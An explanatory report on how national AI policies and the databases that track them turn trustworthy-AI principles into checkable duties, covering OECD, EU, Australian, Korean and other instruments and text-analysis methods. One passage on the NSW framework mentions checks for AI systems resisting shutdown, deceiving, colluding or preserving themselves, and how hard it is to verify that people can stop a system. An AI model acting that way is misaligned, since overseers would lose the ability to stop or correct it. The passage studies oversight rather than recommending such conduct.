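# How National AI Policies Turn Trustworthiness into Checkable Requirements

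## What trustworthiness means in AI policy, and what makes a requirement checkable

In public policy, trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence with the qualities people would want in it before relying on it, usually safety, robustness, fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments with very different legal systems use the term and largely agree on the qualities, but they have found it harder to turn them into duties. If a government orders a named company to run a named test, send the result to a regulator and pay a fine if the result is bad, an outsider can check whether the company has complied. An announcement that AI systems should be safe can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify what anyone must do.

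### Where the language comes from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to two documents from 2019. One is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Under the Recommendation's own five principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being; respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; be transparent and explainable; be robust, secure and safe; and have accountable people behind it. The member governments updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The 2024 revision also addressed loss of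 control by calling for people to have the means to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that now endorse the principles.

The other document came from an independent expert group that advised the European Commission. The group published its ethics guidelines in 2019 and a list of self-assessment questions the year after, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024). The guidelines have seven principles: human autonomy and oversight, technical soundness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness to different groups of people, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Every high-level governance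 framework that the survey outlines either drew on these principles or overlapped heavily with them. National policies therefore resemble each other partly because they share sources, so the resemblance is weak evidence that many governments reached the same view independently.

The OECD's members defined "AI system", "AI actors" and three other terms in their principles for trustworthy AI, but they did not define "trustworthy". Scholars have not settled on a definition either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the concept is contested. Some writers treat trustworthiness as an attribute of the system, others as the user's perception. The difference matters in practice because a survey can measure perception, but a persuasive and dangerous system might score very well on it.

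ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary from the two bodies that coordinate technical standardisation worldwide, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A group within ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, had earlier proposed nearly the same wording after reviewing existing work. According to a note to the entry, verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. On this definition, a system whose makers cannot show that it is safe is not trustworthy, even if it is safe. A policy that lists the qualities of a trustworthy system but drops "in a verifiable way" omits the harder requirement of demonstrating them.

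The definition's weakness is that it leaves open whose expectations count and how high they must be. A system that verifiably meets low expectations would qualify, and under the definition's notes, the relevant characteristics depend on the context, sector and product. In public policy, the government sets the expectations, through documents whose force varies widely.

### Kinds of instrument

An *instrument* is any official document that sets policy, and a *provision* is a clause in it that lays down one rule or recommendation. A national strategy states aims and promises money, and a company cannot breach it. A guideline describes good practice for companies or public bodies that choose to follow it. A procurement rule attaches conditions to government contracts, so it binds only firms that want to sell to the state. A law or decree binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator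 can enforce it. Lawyers call the binding texts *hard law* and the official but non-binding ones *soft law*. The OECD issues both kinds. Its Decisions bind its members, while its Recommendations, including the one on AI, express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best.

Technical standards do not fit neatly into this scheme. Experts from national standards bodies write them, and their use is voluntary until a contract or statute refers to them. The EU AI Act does so, and a company that follows a harmonised standard, one published for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law.

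Whether a policy is legally binding only partly predicts whether people follow it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared 101 policy instruments from places that host no developer of the most capable models. An expert on Japan told them that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 procurement guideline for generative AI applies only to government purchasing, but vendors who want a contract must pass checks before release and again after a major model update.

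A statute can also be binding but hard to check, for example when it requires companies to take "appropriate" measures without saying what counts as appropriate. A reader therefore has to assess separately how strongly a text binds and how easily someone can check compliance with it.

### Six questions

A requirement is checkable when its text answers these questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they measure?
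3. By what method?
4. Against what threshold?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows from failure?

Requirements engineering, the discipline of turning what a customer wants into statements that a tester can pass or fail, regularly deals with these questions about measurement, method and threshold. For example, it turns "The website must be fast" into "The page must load within two seconds for 95 visitors in 100, on a mobile connection, with a thousand people using the site", so that two testers will agree on whether the site meets the requirement. Some definitions in the ISO/IEC vocabulary call for similar detail. Reliability, for instance, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions, and a note adds that whoever states the interval should always state its units. A policy that calls for reliable AI without giving an interval or conditions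 omits details that this definition requires.

The questions of who checks a requirement and what happens when it isn't met come from law, as does an objection to demanding too much precision. Lawyers distinguish *rules* from *standards*, a term they use in a sense unrelated to ISO standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A rule's content is set in advance, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires when applying it to what someone did. Standards can cover situations that the drafters never imagined, while a numerical limit encourages people to stay just within it and may be obsolete within a few years. The OECD deliberately gave up some precision because it wanted principles "flexible enough to stand the test of time". This is a serious argument in the case of AI, which outgrows its benchmarks quickly.

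However, this holds only where an adjudicator exists. "Reasonable care" means something to drivers only because courts have applied the phrase to a great many accidents. A vague threshold is therefore tolerable when somebody has the authority to interpret it and losing a case has consequences.

Requirements are also vague because there are few established metrics for most aspects of trustworthiness. McCormack and Bendechache screened 971 papers, kept 63 relevant to evaluating trustworthy AI, and found established metrics mainly for fairness. For the other six European principles, they could offer only starting points and a few scattered metrics. A drafter who wants to set a threshold for human oversight, for example, has little to copy. This may be one reason why most of the testing provisions Schwab and colleagues examined name a type of test but do not specify the benchmark, the threshold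 or the condition for failure.

### Doing something and achieving something

A *procedural* requirement is a duty to do something, such as publish a plan or run a test, while a *substantive* requirement is a duty to reach a result, such as an error rate below one per cent. Procedural duties appeal to governments because they need no settled metric and inspectors can check them quickly. But a company can perform every prescribed step and still release a harmful system. Schwab and colleagues describe restrictions of this type in Japan and Taiwan, which prescribe certain precautions and treat the obligation as met by anyone who takes them, even if the harm still occurs.

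Suppose a law requires every developer of a large AI model to publish a safety plan. An inspector can confirm that a company has complied by finding the plan on its website, without testing the plan's claims. If the plan says that the model refused 99 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, an auditor with access to the model can test that claim by sending the requests again. Schwab and colleagues make a similar distinction between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether claims about it hold.

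Neither the inspector nor the auditor has shown that the model is safe. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. To show that the model meets this definition, someone must argue that the hundred requests resemble what real attackers will type, and that refusing them is what prevents the harm. Checking compliance, checking a claim and establishing safety take different evidence and very different amounts of work. The duty to publish has some value, because without a published claim the auditor would have nothing to test. But compliance with it is easy to check and proves little about safety, so a count of checkable duties that ignored the difference would make government policies look stronger than they are.

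### One Australian principle and one mandatory framework

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out eight voluntary principles. Under the "reliability and safety" principle, an AI system should reliably do what it was intended to do throughout its life, should not pose unreasonable safety risks, and should be monitored and tested to confirm that it still serves its purpose. In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance that builds on the eight principles.

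The state of New South Wales went further with its own agencies, which must use an AI Assessment Framework. The framework is a workbook with instructions, an assessment of sixteen questions, an optional "deep dive" and a record of sign-off (Digital NSW, *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework*, 2024). The previous version could take more than 40 hours, according to Digital NSW, the state's digital government office, and it left agencies to judge their own level of risk. The new one takes about fifteen minutes and calculates the risk level from the answers.

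| Question | "Reliability and safety" principle | NSW AI Assessment Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody by name | State agencies; not councils, universities or suppliers |
| What is measured? | Whether the system still meets its intended purpose | Features of the use, such as autonomy, data and type of decision |
| By what method? | Monitoring and testing of no stated kind | A scored questionnaire that the agency fills in |
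| Against what threshold? | "Unreasonable" risk, "proportionate" measures | Score boundaries between risk levels |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The agency; a review committee for high and critical risk |
| What follows from failure? | "Ongoing risk management as appropriate" | Extra reviews and advice |

The principle partly answers one of the six questions, and even there whoever builds or buys the system decides its purpose. The framework gives some answer to all six, though several are weaker than they look. Its thresholds sort projects into risk levels that determine how much further review each one gets, but no score certifies a system as safe. The consequences are also internal to the government. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) examined the earlier version and noted that it was mandatory, but that agencies mostly applied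 it to themselves and third parties could not enforce it. The government could also rewrite it at any time.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped with the redesign. Its *Building Trust in Government AI* explains that the designers asked about the underlying conditions that make a use risky and avoided questions such as "Have you used X safeguard?" They tried the scoring on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases of known risk, and it classified them as expected. This is good evidence that the workbook sorts projects sensibly, but not evidence of how any of the sorted systems behaves.

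*NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that, since August 2026, state agencies must adhere to the national ethics principles, including the one on reliability and safety. This makes the principle binding but no easier to check, because its wording is the same. In the table, the entry for who must act would change, while the method and the threshold would stay as vague as before. An agency can now break the principle, but it would be hard to prove that it had. The duties that the new policy adds in its own words are much easier to check: appoint an accountable official, register every AI use, complete an assessment where the registration process calls for one, and refer high-risk and critical cases to the review committee.

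The policy also leaves out automation that only follows predefined rules. Exclusions of this kind can leave out many high-risk systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues applied the earlier framework and the EU AI Act to 163 automated decision systems in the state's government, and three-fifths of those rated high-risk under the framework did not count as AI under the European definition. A duty can therefore be clear on all six questions and still not apply to a system that causes harm.

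Schwab and colleagues report that agencies using the framework face a question about whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and others about deception, collusion and self-preservation. Among 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in twenty jurisdictions, they counted only four that test whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in this framework and one in India's guidelines. If the shutdown question is in the workbook's optional deep dive, an agency could skip it and still complete a valid assessment. If it is among the sixteen mandatory questions, an official would have to answer it, but the answer would satisfy the duty even if no one had tried to shut the system down. To check the answer, someone would have to stop the system in the middle of a task. To establish that people will always be able to stop it, they would also need to know how it behaves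 in situations the trial didn't cover, including any in which stopping would prevent it from finishing what it was built to do.

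## The collections of policy documents and what they leave out

To measure how often governments turn trust language into checkable duties, researchers first need a set of policy documents. Most start from a collection that someone else built, usually for another purpose. That purpose determines what counts as an entry, so researchers can get different answers to the same question from different collections.

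### What governments report to the OECD

The OECD has collected national AI policies through an online survey since 2019. Each government appoints one or more officials, called national contact points, to enter its policies and keep them up to date. In its 2023 guidance to these officials, the OECD poses three main questions: which bodies coordinate AI policy, which initiatives carry out the OECD's recommendations to governments, and which initiatives address ethical issues such as fairness, safety and accountability. For each initiative, the official chooses at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as "Emerging AI-related regulation", or the closest match if none fits. Sub-questions cover the initiative's budget, private funding, the OECD principles concerned and whether anyone has evaluated it. None of the sub-questions listed in the guidance covers who must comply or what happens to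 those who don't.

At that time the database held over 800 initiatives from 69 countries. The OECD has since replaced it with the AI Policy Navigator, which covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. Both OECD analysts and the contact points add entries. A typical record has a summary, a longer overview, a category, a start year and a status such as "active". Some records also state whether the initiative is binding.

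The quality of the entries varies a good deal. In the Navigator's entry for itself, OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), the overview reads "To be determined". Blank entries were already a problem in the older database. When the policy researcher Susan Aaronson tabulated it in *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, she had to remove blanks and duplicates, including an Argentine national plan that appeared twice. She also notes in *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD* that many countries took part in international AI projects they had not reported.

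Self-reporting therefore biases the database in two ways. Governments have much more reason to list a flagship strategy than an unenforced rule. A country with a diligent contact point will also look more active than one whose contact point is busy. The number of entries per country reflects both policy activity and reporting effort, and the database alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

### AGORA and its American weight

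Researchers, rather than governments, collect the documents in the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched it in July 2024 with partners at Purdue University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a document must "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI to be included, which rules out a bill that mentions AI only in its preamble.

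One person screens each document. An annotator then reads the whole text, writes summaries and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and fields of use. A second annotator reviews the result. To test the method, two separate pairs coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was 0.43 for the least reliable code.

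Each AGORA record also includes the document's full text, so researchers can check the original wording. The codes are less useful for finding checkable requirements. The "evaluation" code, for example, applies to text "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems. Compulsory audits and suggestions to run tests get the same code, so counting evaluation codes does not show how many evaluation requirements there are.

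Of the first 168 documents the annotators finished, 140 were United States federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The archive now holds over 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*, and teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University are joining the work. But the documents remain predominantly American and in English, and most are federal, according to the *AI Governance Map* from MIT's AI Risk Initiative, which uses language models to classify AGORA's contents. The initiative warns that patterns in the documents don't represent the world. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start and named more languages and regions as a goal. Until then, a finding that "AI policy" neglects some subject may only mean that United States federal policy neglects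 it.

One sensible response is to ask a narrower question that the collection can answer. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Even this set mixes enacted and proposed texts, and most bills introduced in Congress never become law. Hung and colleagues therefore call what they measure "documentary attention". Changes over time are also hard to interpret. AGORA's annotators began with adopted federal rules and then set out to cover all enacted and proposed federal and state statutes, so the number of proposals in the collection could rise even if legislators were not proposing more.

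AGORA also leaves out most older laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes a regulation applying that Act to discriminatory AI. This keeps the archive manageable, since nobody could list every law that might bear on AI, but the omissions matter more for some sectors than others. Hung and colleagues found that finance and healthcare got less attention in the documents than experts' ratings of their vulnerability would suggest. Both industries are heavily regulated, and the researchers caution that general law and sector rules outside the archive may provide some of the missing protection.

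### Following a law through its stages

The Digital Policy Alert covers far more than AI, including digital taxes, data protection rules and limits on what platforms may publish. Its team has documented over 16,000 policy changes in more than 50 jurisdictions since 2021. Every entry is based on an official source and goes through a two-step review. The database also includes enforcement actions and court rulings, which are needed to judge whether governments apply their rules.

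*The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) defines the tracker's two units as the intervention, which is a regulatory change, and the events that take it from draft to removal. For South Korea's main AI law, Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements in Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence* records that a committee passed the bill on 17 December 2024, the National Assembly adopted it on 26 December, and it was signed on 21 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert files these events under "Design requirement". The signature also appears in its *Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-Based Foundations*, filed under the governance of AI authorities because the law also sets up public bodies.

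This is a reasonable way to help a company that follows only one kind of rule. But one law becomes several records and many events, so the 16,000 changes represent fewer than 16,000 laws, and a country that legislates through one broad statute may seem to pass more laws than it does. In February 2025 the team also added eight African countries to the database, and a chart of African policy based on it could rise for that reason alone.

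The subject label and dates don't show what a company must do, so Fritz and Giardini built a separate mapping that codes the text of AI rules. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) applies it to 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and sorts their contents into 74 regulatory requirements. This mapping addresses checkability much more directly, but its sample is much smaller.

### Recording what is missing

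Schwab and colleagues, who compared twenty jurisdictions, also worked from the text of individual provisions. They used the OECD's Navigator and a similar set of country profiles from UNESCO only for orientation, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They extracted from their 101 instruments 382 provisions that impose or recommend something, in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. Each record normally covers one section of an instrument and holds its exact wording, with a translation where necessary, and codes for matters such as who bears the duty, how strong the language is and what consequence follows.

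Schwab and colleagues' most useful innovation is the *confirmed absence*, a record that a researcher searched for a duty and found none. In an ordinary inventory, a blank entry can mean that a country has no such rule, that nobody looked, or that somebody looked and could not tell. Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence only if the researcher had gone through every type of source for that jurisdiction and an outside expert had reviewed the results without pointing to another instrument. Where they could not complete a search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain" and investigated further.

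Recording absences as well as provisions changes how a count can be read. The dataset contains 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, an average of more than one per jurisdiction. But five of them come from the EU and five from India, and the dataset also records 78 confirmed absences of incident reporting. (There are only twenty jurisdictions, so the absences must be counted at a finer level, probably by instrument.) Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty at all, and France and Germany have none beyond EU law. Half the sample has therefore written no duty of its own, which a list of existing duties would not show.

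Even a confirmed absence depends on what the team searched for. The team looked for duties aimed at general-purpose AI and at harms above a set level of severity, so it would not have counted a rule on reporting near misses or a broad product safety law. It also deliberately left the United States and China out of the sample. The team acknowledges that the EU's high coverage partly reflects how it drew up the categories, because the definitions draw on the EU AI Act.

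Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security, because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and a reader of the public record can't distinguish a secret rule from a missing one. AGORA includes military provisions where the law is public. For example, its codebook illustrates the evaluation code with text that directs the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for AI. Counts from the two sources therefore aren't directly comparable, since the first covers civilian duties and AGORA covers both civilian and military ones.

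### The same Korean law in two collections

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, shows how much can depend on the choice. The Navigator has one entry for it, OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026), which an OECD analyst added in July. Schwab and colleagues call the same law the Framework Act and split it into its relevant sections.

| | OECD's AI Policy Navigator | Schwab and colleagues |
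|---|---|---|
| How is the law filed? | As one of the "other AI policy initiatives", with no entry for binding force | As binding law, with a separate record for each relevant section |
| Which systems are covered? | High-risk and generative AI | Among others, models above a threshold of training computation |
| Is there a duty to test or audit? | "Safety" obligations; a legal basis for voluntary certification and for impact assessments | Article 30, counted as a binding evaluation provision that reaches developers |
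| Is there a duty to report serious incidents? | No mention | None in the law; voluntary guidelines ask financial companies to report to their supervisor |

Korea's law does not require a developer to report a serious accident, according to the provision-level data. A reader of the Navigator's entry might well assume that it does, because the entry records that Korea has legislated for safety and accountability. The guidelines that cover reporting apply to financial companies and set no deadline or penalty. At the end of July, a draft notification that might add a reporting duty for the largest models was still out for consultation.

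On testing, however, the shorter record may be the better guide. Schwab and colleagues say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, yet their findings list Korea's Article 30 among the binding provisions that apply to them. The OECD's word "voluntary" suggests how both statements could be true. If Article 30 is the basis for a certification scheme that nobody has to join, it is a binding provision but imposes no duty to test. Settling this requires reading the law itself, and no one on the Schwab team could read Korean well. They relied on AI-assisted translation, which they checked through back-translation and expert review.

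The Navigator also gives equal weight to very unequal initiatives. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Korea* counts the law as one initiative and a scheme that supplies small firms and startups with 264 graphics processors as another.

On 22 April 2026, South Africa's contact point entered the government's AI policy framework in the Navigator as a first step towards a full national policy. The government withdrew the draft of that full policy the same month, and Schwab and colleagues recorded South Africa as empty in all four of their areas. Both records are correct, because South Africa has an AI policy document but no duty on general-purpose AI. Sources also date the framework differently. OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026) gives October 2024 as its publication date, while Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*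 gives 15 April 2023 as the date the government adopted it.

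## What word counts and topic models show about trust language

Even a modest collection of policy documents holds more text than a small team can read closely, so many researchers count words or use software that groups passages by subject. They consistently find that governments share most of their vocabulary on trustworthy AI but stress different parts of it. These methods cannot measure how often a government turns that vocabulary into a duty, mainly because they largely or entirely ignore the difference between "should" and "shall".

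### Marking terms by hand

The oldest method is annotation, in which a reader tags each phrase that expresses a given idea, so that "treated fairly" and "equitable access" both count as fairness. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) annotated ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They drew up their list of 19 terms while reading, and six trust terms appeared consistently across the documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

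This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers considered only close allies of the United States, and all five countries follow the OECD's Recommendation on AI. They also kept only documents that refer to ethical or trustworthy AI terms "in a substantial way", which makes shared vocabulary likely. Safety is missing from both the six and the list of 19, even though one of Australia's eight principles is "reliability and safety", so its absence may come from how the annotators grouped phrases.

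The researchers then compared the policies with scientific papers. From a merged database of about 184 million publications, a classifier picked out 2.3 million on AI. Of these, 322,209 used at least one trust term in the title or abstract. These terms came from a risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the comparison uses different term lists for policies and papers.

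Accountability is among the most frequent terms in the policy documents and the rarest in the research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, while reliability appeared in 14,812, about 54 times as many. The other common research terms were robustness, safety, security and bias. The governments share six terms, and four of them are among the five that researchers use least.

Toney-Wails and colleagues read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term to check what the words meant. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" abstracts used the word in a technical sense, as in the "weights and biases" of a neural network. About a third of the "reliability" papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine, and one "security" paper was about food security. The raw counts therefore overstate the amount of research on reliable AI. Even if half of the reliability papers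 were excluded, the rest would still outnumber the accountability papers by more than 25 to one.

Most of the accountability papers also discussed the concept or its importance without proposing how to achieve it in a given case. A government that wants to borrow a tested method will find much more on robustness than on accountability. McCormack and Bendechache likewise found a shortage of metrics for most aspects of trustworthiness.

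Yet accountability is largely an arrangement between people, and a government can create it without any research by naming the person who must answer for a system. All five governments stress the word, but only two set out how to assign accountability when public agencies use AI. Canada's directive on automated decisions gives responsibility to the assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the system, or to a named delegate. British guidance makes data protection officers directly responsible for managing data risks. An outsider can find out whether the Canadian official did what the directive requires. The other three countries' documents identify no such person, and counting the word "accountability" would not reveal the difference.

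### How a topic model finds subjects

Annotation is slow, and two annotators may disagree about what a phrase means. A topic model avoids part of this work by finding recurring subjects in a corpus without a list of terms. One widely used model is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words:

P(word in document) = sum over all topics of P(word in topic) × P(topic in document)

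Suppose a strategy is 60 per cent "ethics" and 40 per cent "industry". If the word "fairness" has a probability of 0.02 in the ethics topic and zero in the industry topic, about 12 in every 1,000 words of the strategy should be "fairness". The software works backwards from the word counts, searching for the topics and mixtures that best account for them. It ignores the order of the words. People choose the number of topics, and they name the topics, which the software produces without labels.

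The choice of which words to remove and how many topics to use affects the results a good deal. One analysis of 31 national AI strategies from 2017 to 2021 combined LDA topic modelling with hand coding. The researchers removed common words, country names and terms such as "AI" and "strategy", then ran four statistical tests for the best number of topics. They settled on three because larger numbers were harder to interpret, and named them "Control" (39 per cent of the text), "Development" (32 per cent) and "Promotion" (28 per cent).

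The researchers also coded the same strategies by hand and found thirteen functions of the state. All 31 strategies discuss human capital, meaning education and the recruitment of talent, while 24 discuss ethics and 24 discuss regulation. The researchers sorted the thirteen functions into the same three groups and averaged the results with those from LDA. Most EU members fell under Control. China, Japan, South Korea and several countries of the former Soviet bloc fell under Development, and Britain and the United States under Promotion. New Zealand's strategy was more than 70 per cent Control according to LDA, but averaging in the hand coding moved it to Promotion.

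The groups also mix binding and non-binding policy. The researchers defined ethics as non-enforceable principles and regulation as rules, but put both under Control. A government could score highly on Control by promising a code of ethics and an ethics committee without planning any laws.

### Embed, cluster, label

Many recent studies of AI policy use BERTopic, a newer program than LDA. Grootendorst (2022), who created it, explains that LDA loses the relations between words because it relies on word counts. BERTopic first runs each text through a language model that converts it into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places the text in a space where similar meanings lie close together. A sentence about "audits" can therefore land near one about "independent inspections", even if the two share no words.

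The program then looks for clusters of neighbouring texts. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the nearest text is almost as far away as the farthest, so an algorithm called UMAP first compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds the dense groups and excludes isolated texts as outliers.

To label a cluster, BERTopic joins all its texts together and gives each word a weight:

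W(t,c) = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A / f(t))

Here *t* is a word and *c* is a cluster. The term tf(t,c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, f(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor rewards words that are common in the cluster, and the logarithm reduces the weight of words that are common everywhere. (The BERTopic documentation adds that the software also adjusts tf for the size of the cluster, which does not change the order of words within it.)

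An invented cluster about auditing shows the effect. Assume that clusters average 1,000 words and that the logarithm is the natural one:

| Word | Times in this cluster | Times in all clusters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| audit | 20 | 20 | 79 |
| system | 40 | 400 | 50 |
| shall | 30 | 600 | 29 |

"Audit" ranks first, although it is the rarest of the three, because it occurs nowhere else. "Shall" ranks last because legal texts use it on every subject. The formula is meant to rank such words low, since they don't indicate the topic, but readers can tell from "shall" whether the audits are compulsory.

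Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) show how much human work topic modelling still requires in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*. They applied BERTopic to eight EU documents, from the expert group's ethics guidelines to the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Topic models are meant for large collections, but the researchers had only a few documents and wanted to analyse each one separately, so they split the documents into sentences and treated each sentence as a text. In an initial test on three documents, they compared LDA and BERTopic with a manual analysis and found BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret.

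BERTopic produced 227 clusters, about 14 per cent of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two experts in EU policy assigned up to three themes to each of the rest, arriving at 100 themes in total. The themes are therefore the experts' interpretation of the clusters. Grootendorst describes automatic scores for topic quality as "proxies of what is essentially a subjective evaluation".

### The same words with different emphasis

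In *What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), the same team later extended the method beyond Europe, analysing 13 documents from EU bodies, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. Adding BERTopic's results for all 13 documents brought the total to 157 concepts, which the team sorted into four "meta-themes": technical issues, uses of AI, risks and harms, and governance.

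BERTopic yielded 100 topic labels for the EU documents and 58 for those from other bodies, with only 26 in common. Later EU texts focus on risk management, compliance and enforcement, while the other bodies write more about governance in general, global cooperation and sustainable development. All of them want trustworthy AI, but the researchers see a pattern of "same terminology, different values", in which the bodies use shared phrases such as "human-centric" for different commitments. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, so the corpus covers it more fully than the other bodies.

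Golpayegani and colleagues also found that accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group, is less prevalent in the AI Act and its related guidelines, where terms such as compliance, regulatory enforcement and "AI value chain" have taken its place. The researchers see this as a change in who governs AI and where responsibility lies, and argue that the law still leaves gaps in holding data providers and model developers to account.

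Another possible explanation is that the law replaced the word with something more exact. Under Article 23 of the Act, an importer with sufficient reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must keep it off the market until it is corrected. This rule makes a particular company responsible for a particular act without using the word "accountability". Each explanation could be right for different parts of the Act. A falling word count can accompany either weaker or stronger accountability, and the only way to tell which is to read the articles.

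National strategies also combine common themes in different proportions, according to a 2023 report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The report applied LDA to 213 documents, including national plans from 54 countries. It describes the national plans as often "performative", because governments write them partly for an international audience. If so, a strategy's emphasis may reflect how a government wants to look more than what it will require.

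x.Machina, an open-access platform that maps AI governance, covers more recent strategies. Its co-founders, Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for the LSE Business Review, scored the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They wanted to test the common idea that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model, and they found four clusters that match none of the three. Germany and France share a cluster with Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Denmark, Sweden and Italy are in the same one as the United States, and China is grouped with India, Japan and Estonia.

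This is good evidence against the three-model story as a description of what strategies emphasise, but poor evidence about duties. German and Danish companies are subject to the same EU AI Act, although their governments' strategies fall into different clusters. The older analysis of 31 strategies rated the Danish and Swedish texts as more than 70 per cent Control, while Antoine and Chalmers call the cluster that now contains both countries "Growth-oriented". The two analyses used different methods and perhaps different documents, so the labels do not show that either country changed course. However, the AI Act became law in Denmark and Sweden between the two analyses, and their binding duties grew.

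A country's position on the map also depends on which document represents it. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere. They accept this as part of the finding, since governments write texts for particular purposes at particular times. Neither document would suit a study of obligations, because action plans and recommendations to legislators do not bind companies.

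### Why "should" and "shall" look alike

Researchers often compare documents by *cosine similarity*. In a simple version, for each word that occurs in either text, they count how often each text uses it, which gives a row of numbers for each text. They multiply the two counts for each word, add up the results, and divide by the two rows' lengths multiplied together. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The similarity is 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common.

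"Providers should test systems for safety" and "Providers shall test systems for safety" share five of their six words, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 5 / (√6 × √6), or 0.83. The first sentence is advice, but the second is a legal duty when it appears in a statute.

Many researchers also remove very common words before they compare texts, because words such as "for" and "the" reveal little about the subject. If their list includes the modal verbs, both sentences shrink to "providers test systems safety" and the similarity rises to 1.0. A list that includes "should" but not "shall" would leave a small trace of the difference and give 0.89. The next table compares "Providers shall test systems for safety" with three other sentences, before and after the removal of common words, modal verbs and "not":

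| Other sentence | All words | Common words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Providers should test systems for safety | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Providers shall not test systems for safety | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Developers must check models for hazards | 0.17 | 0 |

By this measure, a duty to test is closer to a ban on testing than to a recommendation to test, and it is farthest from a very similar duty phrased in other words. Embeddings largely fix the last row because they represent meaning. They do little for the first two because all three sentences are about safety testing, and a program that groups texts by subject should put them together. Golpayegani and colleagues removed common words only after BERTopic had computed the embeddings. This can help the model represent each sentence more accurately, but the labels still lack the modal verbs.

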